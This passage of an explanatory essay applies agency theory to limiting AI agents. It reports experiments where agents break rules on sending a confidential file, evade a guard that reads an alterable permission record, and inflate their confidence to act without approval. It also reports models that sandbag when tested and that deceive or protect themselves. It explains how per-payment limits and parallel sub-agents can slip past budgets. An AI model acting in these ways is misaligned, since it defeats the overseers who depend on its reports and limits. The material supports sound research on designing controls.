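An instruction such as "under $200" limits an agent only if the agent follows it. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compares written rules with enforced ones by simulating an agent in charge of a confidential file. An outside specialist offered the highest payoff for the work, but the agent was not supposed to send the file outside without authorisation. Each of four models ran through the same 96 situations under six sets of rules, for 384 episodes per set.

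| Rule | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Short written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Detailed written rule, with the file's original permission shown | 7 |
| Guard that checks a permission record the work can alter | 22 |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0 |

The two zero violation counts have different causes. The agents never tried to break the detailed written rule. With the stronger guard, they attempted violations in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked every attempt. In 44 of those episodes, the agent went on to finish the task properly, so an agent can still complete its work after an action is blocked. Even a written rule that works this well depends on the agent's cooperation, and a small change can weaken it. When the agents also saw the file's original permission, they committed seven violations.

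The weaker guard failed because it relied on the wrong record, and one model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of its 22 failures. Agents in different conditions also received different information about the rule, so the table can't be used to rank written rules against guards in general. X calculates that even with no violations in 384 episodes, the true rate could be almost 1 per cent. At that rate, an agent that handled a thousand such files a day would break the rule about ten times.

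According to Wang, outside enforcement requires that the agent can authorise payments only through the software that runs the checks. That software must read the amount from the payment itself, not from the agent's description of it, and must keep the limits and running totals where the agent cannot change them. If the agent can bypass the checks, Wang's guarantee does not hold. Wang hypothesises that the protocol will block at least 90 per cent of unauthorised payments while stopping or referring at most 5 per cent of legitimate ones.

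Muruaga does have test results, from trials that assumed the model would misbehave. Muruaga inserted the harmful action into the agent's work and recorded whether the surrounding system stopped it. On AgentDojo, a standard set of security tests, the success rate of data theft fell from between 75 and 100 per cent to zero in all four areas tested. Checking each action against the user's declared task cut the success rate of destruction from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent, and of manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. The safeguards also lowered the agents' performance on legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

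### When the capped number is the wrong one

A perfectly enforced limit can still make things worse if it applies to the wrong quantity. In one part of their experiment, Priyanshu and colleagues hid the users' profiles and gave the agents a ten-message inbox instead, with a cap on how many messages they could open. One might expect this cap to reduce steering.

| Emails the agent may open | Price gap, Claude Opus 4.8 | Price gap, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
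|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$2 | −$1 |
| 2 | $248 | $175 |
| 4 | $122 | $129 |
| 6 | $111 | $112 |
| 8 | $67 | $83 |
| All 10 | $59 | $91 |

Lowering the cap from ten emails to two roughly quadrupled the gap for Opus, probably because an agent that can open only two emails picks the two about money and reads nothing else that would dilute their effect. Gemini picked those two in 97 per cent of trials. When the experimenters instead blocked the financial part of the profile, the gap for flights was between −$11 and $17 for all 13 models. As in the persuasion problems described earlier, controlling what the agent learned worked where limiting its activity did not.

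Caps on computing have a similar weakness, because a cap that barely affects one agent can make another useless, and the principal may not know which model the agent is running. Providers measure a language model's output in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and often charge by the token. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, measured how accuracy on mathematics problems rises with the number of tokens a model may use. By their fitted curves, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model capped at 1,000 tokens answers about 80 per cent of the problems, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model answers none, because it needs about that many tokens before it gets any right. With 4,000 tokens, the DeepSeek model reaches about 82 per cent.

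The worst quantity to cap is one that the agent reports about itself. Some systems let an agent act without approval only if it says it is confident enough of success. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that if training rewards an agent both for accurate confidence and for acting without approval, the agent will exaggerate its confidence whenever the reward for acting without approval exceeds the penalty for inaccuracy.

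Suppose, for example, that an agent reports a chance of success r when the true chance is p. It loses (r − p)² for inaccuracy and gains 0.04 if the principal approves. If approval requires a report of at least 90 per cent, the agent will report at least that much whenever the true chance is above 70 per cent, because (0.9 − 0.7)² is 0.04. Even if the principal required a report of 100 per cent, the agent would give one whenever the true chance was above 80 per cent, so no threshold guarantees the 90 per cent the principal wanted. Lovén and colleagues found the predicted inflation in an experiment with 540 configurations and again in two further families of models. They also show that the number of observations needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting an exaggeration half as large takes four times as many observations.

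### Whether agents respond as the theory assumes

A designer can calculate the best cap only if the agent's behaviour follows from fairly stable preferences. X's agents did respond to payoffs. Without a rule, the share of episodes with a violation rose from zero to 20.8 per cent as the payoff from keeping the work inside the organisation fell in steps from 10 to 2. The payoffs from the outside specialist and from authorised transfer stayed at 10 and 9 respectively.

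The agents also responded to differences in wording that should not have mattered. X described the same situations in three equivalent ways. Without a rule, the three versions produced the same outcome, violation or no violation, in only 63.5 per cent of cases. The detailed written rule raised this to 95.8 per cent and the stronger guard to 100 per cent. A limit can therefore make behaviour more predictable as well as safer, but a designer who estimates an agent's inclinations from a single wording may be measuring the effect of that wording.

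Announcing a cap can affect even agents that need less than it allows. In another of X's experiments, four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and each could get at most 30. When X told the agents to maximise everyone's total payoff, two out of 256 agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 when X hid the cap, and 16 did when X showed it. When the agents pursued only their own payoff, showing the cap raised the count from zero to seven. These numbers are small, but they suggest that some agents treat a cap as a recommended amount. With the cap visible, adding a sentence that told the agents to request only what they needed brought the count to zero in both cases.

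Sreenivas and Larson tested a payment contract instead of a cap. In their model, a client delegates mathematics problems to a contractor, which secretly chooses a language model and how many tokens to use. The client sees only how many answers are right and pays the contractor a share of their value. The contractor pays for the computing, so a small share leads it to use the cheaper model.

Suppose a client hires a contractor who can use either of two Llama models, and the client does not observe which. One model has 1 billion parameters, and the other has 3 billion and costs four times as much per token. Perfect accuracy is worth 100 to the client. (The payoffs below are original calculations from the published formulas.) If the client pays 14 per cent of the value, the contractor uses the small model and gets about 43 per cent of the answers right, which leaves the client with 37. Once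 the contractor's share reaches about 37 per cent, it switches to the larger model, accuracy rises to about 70 per cent, and the client keeps 45 despite paying more.

In the experiment, a simple learning algorithm played the contractor for 2,000 rounds. It switched models at a share of 41 per cent, close to the predicted 37, and for most other pairs of models it came within 10 to 15 per cent of the prediction. The experimenters had built the algorithm to maximise its payoff, so the result shows that the theory holds with noisy output from real language models, but it doesn't show that a language model would act like the algorithm. When a stronger language model made the contractor's choices, it generally picked the right model but not the right number of tokens.

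### Estimating the agent's bias

Anyone can watch an AI agent handle the same project a thousand times, often cheaply. This gives a designer one advantage over headquarters, which cannot do the same with a manager. X's study ran 5,280 episodes, and the model calls cost about $3 in total.

Tests like these can supply the prior that most of the theoretical models require. Suppose an employee knows that her agent runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.8 but not on which, and suppose the gaps of $208, $21 and $20 were their biases. The average bias is $83, but under the earlier formula for an unknown bias, she should set the ceiling as if the agent overpaid by $121, the square root of the average squared bias. Nearly all of that figure comes from the $208 bias, so she would gain a good deal by finding out which model she has.

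The estimate applies only to the conditions of the test. The gap for Opus was $198 with a full profile, $59 with a full inbox and $20 when the user asked for the cheapest flight. A new version of the model, a new tool or a different instruction can make an old estimate useless. A bias can also appear where a designer would not expect it. One of X's agents, GPT-4.1 Mini, requested exactly what it needed when it pursued its own payoff, but much more when told to maximise everyone's payoff, apparently because it took the group's total demand as a reason to request more. Allocation efficiency fell from 0.997 to 0.825. X found this only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis. A hidden cap of 30 raised efficiency to 0.958, so in this case a cap helped even though nobody had predicted the bias.

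Tests are also less informative if the agent recognises them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which advanced models detected that they were being evaluated or deliberately underperformed. In the capability model described earlier, such concealment can make testing useless.

If the designer cannot estimate the stronger agent's bias, a weaker but more trusted AI system might observe it case by case, for instance by reading the agent's written reasoning. Bergemann and colleagues analyse such a monitor, which chooses what the stronger agent may do and may itself be biased. They show that if the monitor sets rewards instead of permissions, the designer can restrict which rewards it may choose so that the stronger agent takes the designer's ideal action in every state. This works for any pair of biases, even if the designer knows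 neither, but the monitor must observe the stronger agent's bias correctly and both systems must respond exactly as their rewards imply.

### Small steps and sub-agents

A limit on each payment does little to restrain an agent that can make many. With a limit of $200, it could make 50 payments of $199 and spend $9,950. An overall budget prevents this only if every payment counts towards it, including those still in progress. Wang's software therefore reserves money for payments in progress.

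In Muruaga's design, a sub-agent can never have a higher ceiling than the agent that created it, and it inherits the record of what that agent has already used. If the session's allowance for damage is 1 and the first agent has used 0.4, its sub-agent starts with at most 0.6. Muruaga proves that the allowance cannot grow as a task passes down a chain of agents.

The proof covers a single chain. If the first agent starts two sub-agents in parallel, each might have 0.6 left, and together they could use 1.2 unless they share one count. The ceilings also apply to one session, and Muruaga assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions. A monthly limit needs a count that carries over between sessions.

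Some harms come from a combination of actions and cannot be measured as a running total. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential documents and to email people outside the company, but doing both lets it send the documents out. A check on each action would permit both steps, and a budget would record two small amounts. Muruaga's system therefore keeps a list of forbidden combinations and compares each new request with what the agent has already done. The guarantee holds only if the list is complete and the system handles requests one at a time.

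Misunderstandings can also spread further in longer chains. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to carry out any request that does not break a firm rule. If one agent slightly misstates a task, the next is likely to pass the error on instead of questioning it. An agent may make this kind of mistake while staying within every ceiling.

### Does agency theory carry over?

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that economists' models apply whenever an agent has information that its supervisor lacks and their goals differ. Sub-agents see documents, instructions and intermediate results that never reach the supervisor. Passing everything on would defeat the purpose of delegating, and checking it all can take a person longer than doing the task. As evidence that goals differ, Rauba and colleagues rely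 mainly on experiments in which models deceived people or protected themselves after researchers had placed them in a conflict of goals.

Tomašev and colleagues are more cautious about the second condition. They say most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although poorly chosen training objectives can still lead them astray. They expect this to change as agents start dealing with agents that serve other people. A designer can use a cap in either case, since overspending in the purchasing example has the same effect whether the agent has a hidden goal or misreads what the user wants. Priyanshu and colleagues, who measured such behaviour, explicitly avoid assuming that their agents have intentions or even a utility function.

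One objection is that people often fail to maximise anything consistently, so language models trained on human writing may fail to as well. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train these agents to optimise an objective, which makes it more natural to assume that agents maximise something than that people do. But the objective used in training may differ from whatever the finished agent pursues, which weakens this reply. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the agent's preferences as unknown. They also offer a second reading, in which "preferences" is only shorthand for coherent behaviour. On that reading, the theory applies to the extent that an agent's choices are consistent, which researchers can test. X's results with reworded tasks suggest that consistency varies a good deal with the rules in force.

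Some parts of the theory depend on this assumption more than others. A system that refuses payments above $400 will do so whatever the agent is like. Choosing $400 over $300 requires an estimate of how the agent behaves below the cap, but a moderate error causes only a small loss. More finely tuned rules, such as a list of budgets that leaves a manager exactly indifferent between two of them, are much less suitable for an agent whose choice may change with the wording of a request.

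Agency theory usually excludes payments or makes them costly, but Bergemann and colleagues point out that a designer who trains an AI agent can increase its rewards without spending money. A developer may therefore have instruments that headquarters lacked. The user of a finished agent generally cannot retrain it and can limit it only through permissions and budgets.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), accepts that AI agents create agency problems but argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on systems that make decisions people cannot interpret and that act at great speed and scale. The experiments on enforcement support part of this concern. A guard outside the model can act as fast as the agent, but only against actions that its designer thought to define.

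An older dispute concerns agents more capable than those in any of these experiments. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2019 that research on principals and agents gives no reason to expect catastrophic losses merely because agents become more capable. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?* (2020) that this research rarely considers an agent far more capable than its principal and usually assumes that contracts are enforceable, so in their view it settles little about advanced AI either way. Delegation theory has the same gap, because its agents have better information about the state but cannot find actions that the principal failed to rule out.
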